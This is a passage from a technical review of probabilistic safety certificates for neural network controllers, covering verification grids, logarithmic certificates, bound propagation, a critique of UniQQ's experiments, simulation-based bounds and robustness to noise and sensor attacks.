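B is smallest at g among the safe grid points, so g' must be unsafe. B is at least 1 at unsafe states, which means B(g) is greater than 1. So B is at least 1 at every grid point and greater than 1 − τL_B at every state.

Any lower bound that passes this check is therefore smaller than τL_B, which is 0.0014 with the constants above. The trivial certificate B = 1 fails the check, and if some initial state is also a grid point, no certificate can pass, because B would have to be both at most 1 and greater than 1 there.

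The failure is unavoidable. If B fell strictly at every safe state, it would be a falling certificate, which proves that the system eventually becomes unsafe.

The check in the technical report of Zhi and colleagues' 2024 paper has this problem. Their training loss includes the same margin at every sampled safe state, so it imposes a condition that no useful certificate can meet. The networks that gave their positive lower bounds on the probability of safety over unlimited time must have passed a different check or a faulty version of this one. For example, a program with the wrong noise weights could accept them.

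One remedy is to exempt a region from the step condition. In the example we exempted R, where |s| has its minimum, and 36 grid points were enough. Without the exemption, the check would fail at s = 0 on every grid. For a safety bound, another proof must guarantee permanent safety from every state in the exempt region. A certificate whose conditions hold for every noise value can supply that proof, and it avoids the failure at the minimum because its values may be negative. For example, with r = 0.5, B(s) = |s| − 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the step condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at every state, so a grid of 51 points on [−2, 2] is enough.

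The other remedy is to pay for the margin in a bound over T steps. If the expected next value is at most B(g) at every grid point, then B rises by at most ζ on average at any safe state, and the safety probability over T steps is at least

1 − B(s₀) − ζT.

A network that fails only because of the strict margin can still provide a useful guarantee this way, but the penalty ζT grows with the horizon T. Keeping ζT at 0.01 for T = 1,000 requires a margin ζ of 0.00001. With two state variables, this multiplies the 4.9 × 10⁷ grid points by a million.

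The check for an upper bound over unlimited time has a similar problem. The margin requires B to rise in expectation at every safe state, which is impossible in a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The verifier can easily avoid this problem by skipping states where B = 0. The original condition holds automatically at those states, because the expected next value of B cannot be negative.

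### Logarithmic certificates

A higher required probability of safety, ρ, calls for an even finer grid because it increases the Lipschitz constant of the reach-avoid supermartingale V. V must rise from 1 on the initial states to K = 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe states, which is a million for ρ = 0.999999. In the running example, these two sets of states are 0.8 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at least about 1.25 million. Dividing V by a million does not allow a coarser grid, because it shrinks V's expected decrease by the same factor.

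Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of V instead. A logarithmic certificate U satisfies

- U(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s,
- U(s) ≥ log K for every unsafe state s,
- log E[exp(U(s')) | s] ≤ U(s) − ε for some ε > 0, at every state s outside the target with U(s) < log K.

Then exp(U) is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same. But U only has to increase from 0 to log 1,000,000 (about 13.8), so its Lipschitz constant in the example can be as low as 17.3.

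The logarithmic check can use a coarser grid mainly because it requires exp(U) to fall by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes U at the next state by at most τC, where C = L_U · L_f(1 + L_π), and so multiplies exp(U) there by at most exp(τC). If ρ = 0.9999, C = 20, τ = 0.001 and U is at least 5 in a cell, then exp(U) is at least 148.4 there, and the logarithmic check accepts any expected next value below 148.4 · exp(−0.02) = 145.5. A check with the global Lipschitz constant of exp(U) has to subtract 200 from 148.4, which leaves −51.6, and no positive function can pass. It would need a grid more than 60 times as fine along each axis to accept values up to 145.5.

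The same effect appears in one dimension with the proportional sensor error, where |s|⁸ falls on average to 41 per cent of its current value at every state except 0. At s = 0.2 the absolute fall is only 0.0000015, but the fall measured by the logarithmic condition is 0.89, as it is at every other state except 0. Even with the logarithmic condition, the target must still contain the states where U is smallest.

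Badings and colleagues also compute smaller Lipschitz constants. The standard bound multiplies the largest possible effect of each layer, as if the input that matters most to one layer always fed the most sensitive neuron of the next. Take the network

ReLU(4x − y) + 2 · ReLU(y − x).

A change in x affects the two neurons by 4 + 1 = 5, and the output layer multiplies a neuron by at most 2, so the standard bound is 10. But the first neuron, on which x has the larger effect, has an output weight of only 1. Weighting the neurons by their influence on the output reduces the bound to 6. The second improvement writes ReLU(z) as the average of z and |z|. For the z part, the layers' matrices can be multiplied before taking absolute values, so opposite effects cancel. Together the two methods give 4, which is exact for this network. Reducing the constant from 10 to 4 reduces the number of grid points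 by a factor of about 6 for two state variables and 39 for four.

With these techniques, Badings and colleagues report proofs for required probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

### Checks with solvers and linear bounds

Abate and colleagues avoid the grid by giving the conditions to an SMT solver, which either confirms them for every state or returns a counterexample. This check needs no margin, but it requires a formula for the expected next value, and its running time grows quickly with the size of the network. Some solvers also work with a numerical tolerance. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training with Hard Constraints* that such solvers may return counterexamples that are not real violations, which lengthens the training.

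Linear bound propagation is a compromise between solvers and plain intervals. It bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the state. On [−0.2, 0.2], the function (s + 0.2)/2 is an upper bound for ReLU(s), and (0.2 − s)/2 is an upper bound for ReLU(−s). Since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), adding the two bounds cancels the terms in s and gives an upper bound of 0.2 on |s|, which is exact, whereas plain intervals gave 0.4.

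In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend the method to continuous-time systems without noise. The condition includes the product of the certificate's gradient and the dynamics, so they need linear bounds on gradients and on products. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the inequality (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ ay + bx − ab. They divide the states into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and split each undecided simplex in half at the midpoint of its longest edge. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, the simplex contains a real counterexample.

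They ran their method and the SMT solver dReal on the same networks. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Their method verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The hardest benchmark, on which they did not run dReal, took 36 minutes and required about three million simplices. The number of regions can therefore still become very large, even though each one takes very little time to check.

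These speeds do not apply directly to random systems, where every region also needs a bound on an expectation. Mathiesen and colleagues had already used linear bound propagation in 2023 for certificates of discrete-time random systems.

### Training on bounds instead of samples

A network can have zero loss at every sample and still violate a condition between samples. Kong and colleagues prevent this by computing the loss from bounds over whole cells. For the unsafe set, for example, the hinge term compares the required value with a lower bound on the network's output over the cell. If the total loss reaches zero, the network satisfies every condition at every state, and no separate verifier is needed. If a network satisfies the conditions with some margin, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough, provided the bounds tighten as the cells shrink.

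Kong and colleagues train reach-avoid certificates for continuous-time systems with random disturbances. The certificate must strictly decrease on average only outside the goal set, which avoids the problem described above. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest violations and periodically merges neighbours. It can also train the controller together with the certificate. They report results for systems with up to five state variables.

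For systems with more state variables, they sample states instead of using cells and train only the last layer of the network. Training is then a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve at very large sizes. They report results for at least ten state variables, but the guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold except on a set of states that has small probability under the sampling distribution.

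That exception matters because trajectories may spend much of their time in the small set, which can also be wide in ten dimensions. For example, a cube with one ten-thousandth of the volume of [−1, 1]¹⁰ has sides 40 per cent as long as the region's. The supermartingale argument requires the conditions to hold at every safe state the system can visit, so a certificate with unknown violations proves no bound on the safety probability. It may still be a good candidate for a complete check.

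### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a value function, which looks much like a certificate. A controller's value function gives the expected total future reward from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for suitable rewards, if a controller satisfies an omega-regular property with probability one, its value function contains a certificate for that property.

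In the simplest case, the controller earns a reward of 1 at every step in a set that it reaches with probability one and then never leaves. No state has a value above 1/(1 − γ), so

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − (value of s)

is never negative. On the way to the set, the rewards come closer and count for more, so the value rises on average and W falls. If the expected time to reach the set is at most H steps, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step on average.

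For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this guaranteed fall is only 0.0037, while W can be as large as 100. An error of e in the value function can change the fall by up to 2e, so a neural approximation would have to be accurate to within about 0.0018 at every state to be sure of passing the check. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee this accuracy. The experiments in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* use a random grid world with finitely many states, so a computer can solve the equations for the value function directly.

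The theorem also assumes that the controller satisfies the property with probability one, which is what a reviewer wants to find out. It gives a reason to try a value function as a candidate certificate, but a proof still requires checking the certificate conditions. A value function is also a candidate for the upper bound over unlimited time. If the only reward is 1 at the first entry into the unsafe set, the value function is exactly the best upper-bound certificate for that γ.

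### Signs of a bad check

A check that treats sampled expectations as exact is a warning sign. Suppose a state leads to failure at the next step with probability 0.0001. A hundred sampled next states will include no failure 99 per cent of the time. Statistics can bound the error, but this needs very many samples. Suppose B lies between 0 and 1, and its expectation must be estimated to within 0.001 at all 4.9 × 10⁷ grid points, with at most a one in a million chance that any estimate is off by more. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 16 million samples per point, and the result holds with high confidence but is not a proof.

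A check that tests the conditions only at sampled states is incomplete, however many samples it uses. A report of a complete check should include the method used to cover the states in between, such as grid spacing with Lipschitz constants, or bounds on cells. The Lipschitz constants must be proven upper bounds. The steepest slope among sampled pairs of states is only a lower bound on the constant, so using it can make the margin required at the grid points too small.

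The check must account for rounding error, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. A certificate V for ρ = 0.999999 reaches values this large, so rounding alone can hide a decrease of 0.01 or create a false one. A sound program rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, or it adds a proven limit on the rounding error to the margin. A logarithmic certificate reduces the problem if the program doesn't compute the large exponentials directly.

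A reviewer with access to the verifier can also test it on systems with known answers. The running example with r = 1 eventually fails with probability one, so the verifier has a bug if it accepts a positive lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. In the chain with a harbour, the safety probability from the starting state is 0.75. If the verifier rejects every certificate for a positive lower bound there, it probably requires the certificate to decrease strictly at the harbour.

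## What the experiments show

Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four standard control tasks. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pendulum, it has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, and the controller has to bring the whole system to rest. B1 is a small nonlinear system that has to stay out of a dangerous region. The technical report by Zhi and colleagues gives the sizes:

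| Task | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | A push of +1 or −1 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 layers of 200 neurons | Continuous |
| Tora | 4 | 2 layers of 200 neurons | Continuous |
| B1 | 2 | 2 layers of 100 neurons | Continuous |

The certificates are smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The sensor error for each state variable is uniform on [−r, r], with the same r for every variable regardless of its units. In CartPole, when r is 0.01, the measured cart position and pole angle can therefore each be off by up to 0.01. For comparison with the proofs, Zhi and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 random initial states.

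### Proofs of almost-sure safety

The published version reports these results, where "Unknown" means that UniQQ found no certificate within the time limit:

| Task | r | Ordinary certificate | 2-inductive certificate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | Proved | Not reported | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.01 | Unknown | Proved | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.03 | Unknown | Not reported | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | Proved | Not reported | 0 |
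| Pendulum | 0.01 | Unknown | Not reported | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | Unknown | Not reported | 720 |
| Tora | 0 | Proved | Not reported | 0 |
| Tora | 0.02 | Unknown | Proved | 0 |
| Tora | 0.04 | Unknown | Not reported | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0 | Proved | Not reported | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | Proved | Not reported | 0 |
| B1 | 0.2 | Unknown | Not reported | 43 |

UniQQ reports a proof in seven of the twelve cases, but four of those seven have no noise. The other three are among the eight noisy cases; one proof uses an ordinary certificate and two use 2-inductive certificates.

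In the other five systems, some simulated runs failed, which is more informative than a result of "Unknown". If a system were almost surely safe from every initial state, a failed run would have probability zero. So unless the simulator is at fault, these five systems are not almost surely safe, and no search could have found a valid certificate for them.

The failure counts are harder to interpret, because Zhi and colleagues do not give the total number of runs next to them. Taken literally, the set-up gives 100 million runs per noise level, so Tora's 1,113 failures would be about one run in 90,000. If the table counts only 10,000 runs, the rate is about one in nine. The Pendulum counts are also odd, because tripling the error raised the number of failures only from 675 to 720, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps most of the failures come from a few initial states where almost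 any error causes failure.

Zhi and colleagues note that no run failed in any case with a proof, and they take this as evidence that the method works. This is a fairly weak test because it would have exposed a faulty verifier only if the verifier had accepted a certificate for one of the five systems that visibly fail. The learner may never have produced a convincing candidate for those systems.

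To check the certificates in the two 2-inductive proofs, the technical report requires B to fall by the margin ζ in a single step at every grid point. No function can pass this check, because B cannot fall at the grid point where it is lowest. The strict-margin trap therefore rules out every certificate here, not just the useful ones. Even if a function could pass, it would already prove safety one step at a time, so looking two steps ahead would gain nothing. UniQQ must have checked these two certificates in some other way, or incorrectly. On the published text alone, the best evidence that CartPole is safe at r = 0.01 is the simulation.

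CartPole also falls outside the theory because its controller outputs only +1 or −1. The grid check requires a Lipschitz constant for the controller, and a controller that jumps between two values has none. A simple repair is to check the condition for both a left and a right push wherever the possible readings could produce either. This makes the condition harder to satisfy near the switching points, so a certificate that passed the original check might fail the repaired one.

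### How long the searches took

The searches ran on a workstation with a 32-core processor and one graphics card. Each search took three rounds of training and checking on average, and each round produced about 1,800 counterexamples. The technical report lists the times in seconds:

| Certificate | CartPole | Pendulum | Tora | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | 1,755.2 | 1,433.7 | 623.0 | 1,022.3 |
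| Almost-sure safety, k-inductive | 1,059.3 | 811.9 | 415.8 | 566.7 |
| Lower bound, unlimited time | 2,318.5 | 1,941.6 | 280.3 | 587.4 |
| Lower bound, unlimited time, 2-inductive | 1,876.0 | 1,524.0 | 218.5 | 313.6 |
| Upper bound, unlimited time | 2,891.9 | 2,282.7 | 895.1 | 1,127.3 |
| Upper bound, unlimited time, 2-inductive | 2,275.3 | 1,491.5 | 650.7 | 840.1 |
| Linear lower bound, T steps | 3,127.5 | 2,015.5 | 396.4 | 775.9 |
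| Exponential lower bound, T steps | 3,359.0 | 2,218.3 | 429.6 | 824.7 |
| Linear upper bound, T steps | 3,277.8 | 2,076.8 | 340.6 | 894.2 |
| Exponential upper bound, T steps | 3,509.1 | 2,272.2 | 501.7 | 1,184.6 |

Zhi and colleagues report that 2-inductive certificates for the bounds over unlimited time took 25 per cent less time on average. This matches the saving in total time over the four tasks. Individual savings range from 19 per cent for CartPole's lower bound to 47 per cent for B1's lower bound.

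The 2-inductive lower bound is weaker because it subtracts B(s₀) twice. For CartPole, accepting this weaker bound shortens the search from 39 minutes to 31. Someone deciding whether to approve a controller would normally wait the extra eight minutes for the stronger bound. Looking two steps ahead makes more sense when the ordinary search finds nothing.

The technical report attributes the differences between tasks to the number of state variables, and compares CartPole, which has four, with B1, which has two. But Tora also has four, and it took less time than B1 for all ten kinds of certificate. In systems this small, the dynamics and the controller evidently matter at least as much as the number of state variables.

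Zhi and colleagues criticised Bacci and Parker's method for taking 50 minutes to verify 7 steps of a pendulum. Their own method, UniQQ, took 34 minutes to compute a linear lower bound for a pendulum. For the cart with a pole, Bacci and Parker's method took about 30 minutes and UniQQ took 52. The noise and the computers differ, so these times don't show which method is faster. UniQQ's advantage is that one certificate gives a bound for every horizon, whereas Bacci and Parker's method needs more computation for each extra step.

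The average search spent 846 seconds on training and 498 on checking, which seems short for a complete grid check in four dimensions. Suppose all 2,318.5 seconds of the CartPole search for a lower bound had gone into evaluating the certificate a billion times per second. With ten noise cells per variable, each grid point needs 10,000 evaluations, so there would be time for about 2.3 × 10⁸ points, or 123 along each axis. On the region [−1, 1]⁴, with the constants that earlier gave a margin of 35τ, the certificate would then have to fall by more than 1 on average at every safe grid point, which is impossible if it starts below 1 and never goes negative. CartPole's actual region and constants are different, and bounds on whole cells can be more efficient than a grid. Still, judging by these times, UniQQ seems to have either used a much coarser grid than the theorem requires or checked the condition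 some other way.

### The probability bounds

Zhi and colleagues plot their lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety with the simulated frequencies, which fall between the bounds. Over a fixed number of steps, the exponential upper bounds are always tighter than the linear ones, and the exponential lower bounds become tighter than the linear ones as the horizon grows.

Each plotted bound is a mean over the 10,000 initial states. If every individual bound is correct, their mean correctly bounds the average safety probability of those states, but it is not a guarantee for the worst one. Suppose the lower bound is 0.99 for 9,900 of the states and 0.2 for the other 100. The mean is then 0.982, which is above a required safety probability of 0.95, but the bounds don't show that the system meets this requirement from those 100 states.

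The same paper's definition of probabilistic safety requires the bounds to hold for every initial state, which the plotted means do not show. One of the certificate's conditions is B(s) ≤ ε for every initial state, and the verifier checks it over the whole initial set. The probability of staying safe over unlimited time is therefore at least 1 − ε from any initial state. This bound would be more useful to a reviewer than the mean.

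The agreement with simulation is also less impressive than it looks, because training pulls the bounds towards the simulated frequencies. A network that ignored the physics and memorised one minus the simulated frequency at each start would give "bounds" that match the simulation almost perfectly but prove nothing. Only the check of the step condition separates this network from a real certificate. If agreement with the simulation is the only reason to believe a bound, it would be better to use the simulation directly, since it gives a sharper estimate.

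Several of the printed theorems and checks are wrong. The linear lower bounds over T steps are the best supported, because their theorem is correct and their check lets B rise by up to c per step, which leaves room for the margin. They would still need correct noise weights, and CartPole would need the repair for its two-valued controller. The other bounds need rechecking against corrected conditions before anyone relies on them. Some may be right, since a network can satisfy the corrected conditions even if it could never have satisfied the printed ones. The published paper links to an archive on figshare, and if it contains the trained networks, someone could recheck the bounds without training new ones.

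Zhi and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without the simulation term. In the evaluation, they report an average improvement of 47.5 per cent for lower bounds and 31.7 per cent for upper bounds. But in the introduction of both the published paper and the technical report, they give 47.5 per cent as the largest improvement.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. For a system with a safety probability of 0.95 and a lower bound of 0.60, increasing the bound by 47.5 per cent would give 0.885, while reducing the gap between the bound and the true probability by 47.5 per cent would give only 0.766. A reviewer who requires 0.85 would approve the system in the first case but not in the second. The comparison still supports the qualitative claim that training with simulation results gives tighter bounds, provided both sets of networks went through the same correct check.

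### What plain simulation can establish

Simulation can give a statistical bound on the probability of failure without a certificate. If each run from a given initial state fails independently with probability p, then n runs all stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n. So if 10,000 runs all stay safe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the true value were higher, the chance of at least one failure in those runs would have been more than 95 per cent.

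Raising the confidence level to 99.9999 per cent raises the limit from the same 10,000 runs only to 0.0014, less than five times as high. The remaining statistical doubt is therefore rarely the main weakness of simulation. However, an engineer has to use fresh runs for the final controller. If they retrain the controller until a batch of runs shows no failures, that batch no longer supports the stated confidence.

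In the running example with r = 0.8, simulation supports a much higher safety probability than the certificates do. From s₀ = 0.2, the best certificate of the form sᵖ proved a safety probability of 0.962 over five steps, which falls short of a 0.99 requirement. The true failure probability is at most 0.000075, so a batch of 10,000 runs has at least a 47 per cent chance of producing no failures. That result would give a lower limit of 0.9997 on the safety probability, and one failure would still give 0.9995. Anyone willing to accept a statistical guarantee for this start and horizon has good grounds to approve the controller.

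Simulation can also justify rejecting a controller. If 43 of 10,000 runs from one start fail, the 95 per cent interval for the failure probability is 0.0031 to 0.0058, so the controller clearly does not meet a limit of one failure per thousand runs. Very rare failures take many more runs to measure. In the same example, the probability of failing within three steps is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and it takes about 25 million safe runs to bring the upper limit down to that value.

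Zhi and colleagues' design uses 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starts. If none of these 100 million runs fails, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure probability averaged over the starts is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. For the start with the highest failure probability, the limit is weaker, at 3 × 10⁻⁴, because it rests on only 10,000 runs.

The sample lets us bound how common bad starts are, but not the failure probability of the worst unsampled start. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.03 per cent of the initial set has a failure probability above 0.002. In four dimensions, a cube with 0.03 per cent of the initial set's volume is still 13 per cent as wide, so the bad starts could plausibly form a single region of that size. A vehicle that started most of its trips there would face a failure probability above 0.002 on each of those trips.

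The other limitation is the time horizon. With r = 0.8, the system eventually fails with probability one, but five-step runs would not show this, no matter how many were done.

| Evidence | Initial states | Horizon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly checked certificate for a lower bound over unlimited time, with B ≤ ε at the start | All | Unlimited | Safety probability at least 1 − ε |
| Mean of correct lower bounds over 10,000 starts | Those starts, on average | The horizon of the bounds | Average safety probability at least the mean |
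| 10,000 safe runs from one start | That start | Length of the runs | Failure probability at most 3 × 10⁻⁴, with 95 per cent confidence |
| 10,000 safe runs from each of 10,000 starts | Those starts | Length of the runs | Failure probability at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ on average and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst, each with 95 per cent confidence |
| One failed run | At least some starts | Length of the run or longer | The system is not almost surely safe |

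Certificates and simulation work well together. A certificate is worth computing when the requirement covers every initial state or a horizon too long to simulate. Simulation takes little compute and can show beforehand whether the requirement is plausible. It can also show how far the proven bound is from the true value.

### Larger systems and higher probabilities

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* tests its neural certificate method on three control tasks with process noise. For the inverted pendulum, it proves a probability of at least 92.1 per cent that the system reaches its target while staying safe. This bound holds from every initial state because the certificate has to be at most 1 on the whole initial set. But in these experiments the method trains the controller together with the certificate, so the result shows that a controller with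 this guarantee exists. It is weaker evidence of how often one could verify a controller that somebody else had trained for performance alone. The same caution applies to Badings and colleagues' proofs for required probabilities of up to 99.9999 per cent, because their learner also adjusts the controller.

The systems tested remain small. In 2026, Kong and colleagues reported complete certificates for random systems with up to five state variables, one more than CartPole and Tora each have. Reachable-set analysis has handled a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but only for 50 steps and without noise.

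The statistical bound from simulation does not depend on the number of state variables, because the calculation uses only the number of runs and the number of failures. After 10,000 safe runs, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 3 × 10⁻⁴ whether the system has two state variables or two hundred. For a noisy system the size of that quadrotor, it is currently much easier to obtain a statistical bound for chosen starting states and a fixed time horizon than a certificate.

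## When the noise model is wrong or an attacker chooses the noise

A proven bound on the safety probability applies to one noise distribution, and so does the result of a simulation that samples from it. Engineers usually estimate the distribution from data and may get it wrong, and an attacker who tampers with the sensor need not follow any distribution. Zhi and colleagues name malicious attacks as one source of sensor errors, but their model draws every error from a single fixed distribution. Only some of their guarantees also hold against an attacker.

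### An attacker who sees the state

Suppose an attacker sees the true state at every step and then chooses any error in W, the support of the noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in their 2020 work on attacks against a controller's observations.

A certificate whose step condition holds for every noise value covers this attacker without change, because the condition limits B at the next state for every error in W, whether chance or an attacker selects it. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* that worst-case safety over unlimited time extends to adversarial disturbances of bounded size. In the running example with r = 0.7, just below the threshold of 5/7, no choice of errors up to 0.7 can cause a failure.

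With r = 0.8, an attacker can force a failure in three steps from s = 0.2 by choosing an error of −0.8 each time. Random errors cause a failure within three steps with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The certificate s¹⁶ proves a safety probability of at least 0.962 over five steps, but only for random errors, under which its value rises by at most 0.0075 per step on average. Under the attack, its value rises from nearly 0 to 0.0013, then to 0.155, and then past 1.

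This attacker doesn't need to see the state, because a constant error of −0.8 pushes the system past 1 within five steps from every safe state. Seeing the state only saves time, by letting the attacker push towards the nearer edge. From −0.2, for example, a constant error of −0.8 takes four steps to push the system out of the safe range, and +0.8 takes three. A sensor stuck at its largest error can therefore do almost as much damage as a deliberate attack.

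An upper bound on the safety probability under random noise also holds under the worst attack, but a lower bound may not. An attacker who can choose any error in the noise's support can also imitate the noise, so the worst attack is at least as harmful as the noise. A controller that fails a requirement under random noise therefore also fails it under the worst attack.

### Small errors in the distribution

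The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most η, we can draw a pair of errors, one from each distribution, that differ with probability at most η.

Now run two copies of the system from the same start, one with errors from the stated distribution and one with errors from the true distribution, and draw the errors in such pairs. The copies visit the same states until the first time their errors differ. The probability that this happens within T steps is at most

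1 − (1 − η)ᵀ ≤ ηT,

so the two safety probabilities over T steps differ by at most ηT. If someone has proved a safety probability of 0.99 over 100 steps and η is 0.001, the guarantee drops to 0.89.

The true distribution may depend on the state and the past, as long as it stays within η of the stated one at each step, conditional on the past. The result therefore also covers an attacker who gains control of the sensor with probability at most η at each step, independently of the past, and then chooses any error.

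The bound 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ cannot be improved in general. A machine that never breaks is safe for T steps with probability 1, and one that breaks with probability η at each step is safe for T steps with probability (1 − η)ᵀ, so the two probabilities differ by exactly the bound. *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) also gives a two-state chain for which its bound is exact. That paper defines total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, so its distances are twice as large as the ones here.

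Small values of η are hard to establish from data. To keep the loss in the guaranteed probability of safety to at most 0.01 over T steps, η must be at most 0.01/T. At 95 per cent confidence, ruling out one known kind of fault that occurs with probability 0.01/T per reading takes about 300T readings without the fault. For a trip of 30,000 steps, that is nine million readings, or 50 hours at 50 readings per second. Ruling out every other change in the distribution would take more readings.

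### Why the protection disappears over unlimited time

In the running example with r = 0.7, the system stays safe forever with probability one. Suppose the sensor also produces an error of 3 with probability 10⁻⁴ at each step. From any safe state, such an error puts the next state between −2.6 and −1.6, which is unsafe. The probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is still 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, but the probability of staying safe forever is 0. The certificate was correct for its stated noise support, which does not include an error of 3.

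*Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) proves that the same thing can happen to every system with a positive safety probability over unlimited time. If, at each step, the system follows its usual dynamics with probability 1 − δ and jumps with probability δ to a random state that has some chance of being unsafe, then the chance of failure per step has a positive lower bound. The system therefore eventually fails, however small δ is. The paper concludes that methods that work over a fixed horizon by keeping the one-step error small do not extend directly to unlimited time.

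A small error does less harm if it changes only the probabilities of transitions that were already possible. In the three-state chain with a harbour, raising the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.11 and lowering the chance of staying put from 0.6 to 0.59 reduces the safety probability from 0.75 to 0.73. Giving the harbour a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the unsafe state reduces the safety probability to 0. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, under an assumption called constant support, values vary continuously with the transition probabilities. This assumption excludes changes like the one to the harbour.

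Comparisons between models can be just as fragile. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a measure of how differently two states of a Markov chain behave. Two machines that never break are at distance 0, but if one of them gains a tiny chance of breaking at each step, the distance jumps to 1. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether the distance between two given states can jump in this way. An engineer who estimated the transition probabilities from data could use it to check whether a comparison depends on some of them being exactly zero.

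| Guarantee for the stated noise | Distribution within η of the stated one at each step | Attacker confined to the support |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for every noise value in the support | At least 1 − ηT over T steps, nothing over unlimited time | Still safe |
| Lower bound l over T steps | At least l − ηT | Nothing |
| Lower bound l over unlimited time | At least l − ηT over T steps, nothing over unlimited time | Nothing |
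| Upper bound u over T steps | At most u + ηT | At most u under the worst attack |

### Certificates for a whole set of distributions

Some certificates cover many noise distributions even though they were not designed to. For B(s) = s² in the running example, the expected next value depends on zero-mean noise only through its variance. With r = 0.8 the variance is 0.213, so the geometric bound of 0.553 over five steps holds for all zero-mean noise with at most this variance, including Gaussian noise. The certificate s¹⁶ gives a much higher bound, but its expected next value depends on the average of δ¹⁶ and on many other averages. Fochesato and colleagues use only quadratic certificates, partly because the averages of higher powers are often unavailable in practice, for instance when engineers have to estimate them from past data.

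A robust certificate is built to cover a chosen set of noise distributions. Its condition replaces the expected next value with the largest expected next value over the set. For a lower bound on the probability of safety over T steps, let c be the most that B can rise on average in one step under any distribution in the set. The same proof then shows that the linear bound holds for the whole set, even if an adversary picks a new distribution from it at every step after seeing the state.

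In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define the set as every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of a stated one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. They also prove an exponential version of the bound. A sign condition in their theorem is equivalent to L ≥ 1, the side condition missing from the exponential theorem of Zhi and colleagues.

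The Wasserstein distance is suited to errors whose values are shifted slightly from those in the noise model. Suppose a digital sensor rounds its readings to the nearest 0.001. In any given state, the error can then take only finitely many values, so its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 1 and the bound with ηT is useless. The Wasserstein distance is at most 0.0005, because rounding moves each reading by no more than that.

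A simple way to make a certificate robust uses its slope. If changing the error by some amount changes B at the next state by at most K times that amount, the worst expected next value is at most Kθ above the stated one. For sᵖ in the running example, capped at 1, K is 0.7p. With r = 0.8, s₀ = 0.2 and T = 5, the lower bounds become:

| B | θ = 0 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.437 | 0.430 | 0.367 |
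| s⁴ | 0.867 | 0.853 | 0.727 |
| s⁸ | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.663 |
| s¹⁶ | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.402 |

The best certificate for a known distribution is nearly the worst one at θ = 0.01, because s¹⁶ is so steep near the edge of the safe set. When the noise distribution is uncertain, it is therefore better to include that uncertainty in the search for the certificate than to only check afterwards how much the bound weakens.

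Chen and colleagues compute a sharper bound using a penalty λ ≥ 0 per unit distance that an error is moved. The worst expected value of B at the next state is at most λθ plus an average over the stated errors. For each stated error δ̂, the term in the average is the maximum, over all errors δ in the support, of B at the next state minus λ|δ − δ̂|. Every λ gives a valid bound, and the λ that minimizes the bound gives the exact worst case. Setting λ = K gives the simple bound above. With θ = 0 the result is the ordinary expectation, and with a very large θ it is the value for the worst error in the support, so varying θ covers the range from a known distribution to an attacker who chooses the error.

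In their first experiment, a heating controller had to bring a room to between 24.4 and 24.6 degrees within 12 steps with probability at least 0.9. The designer had between 1 and 40 samples of the disturbance but did not know its distribution. Over 100 repetitions for each sample size, the robust design met the requirement 99 or 100 times. A design that treated the samples as the true distribution met it 54 times with one sample and 86 times with 40. With five samples, one design reached the target safely with probability only 0.35.

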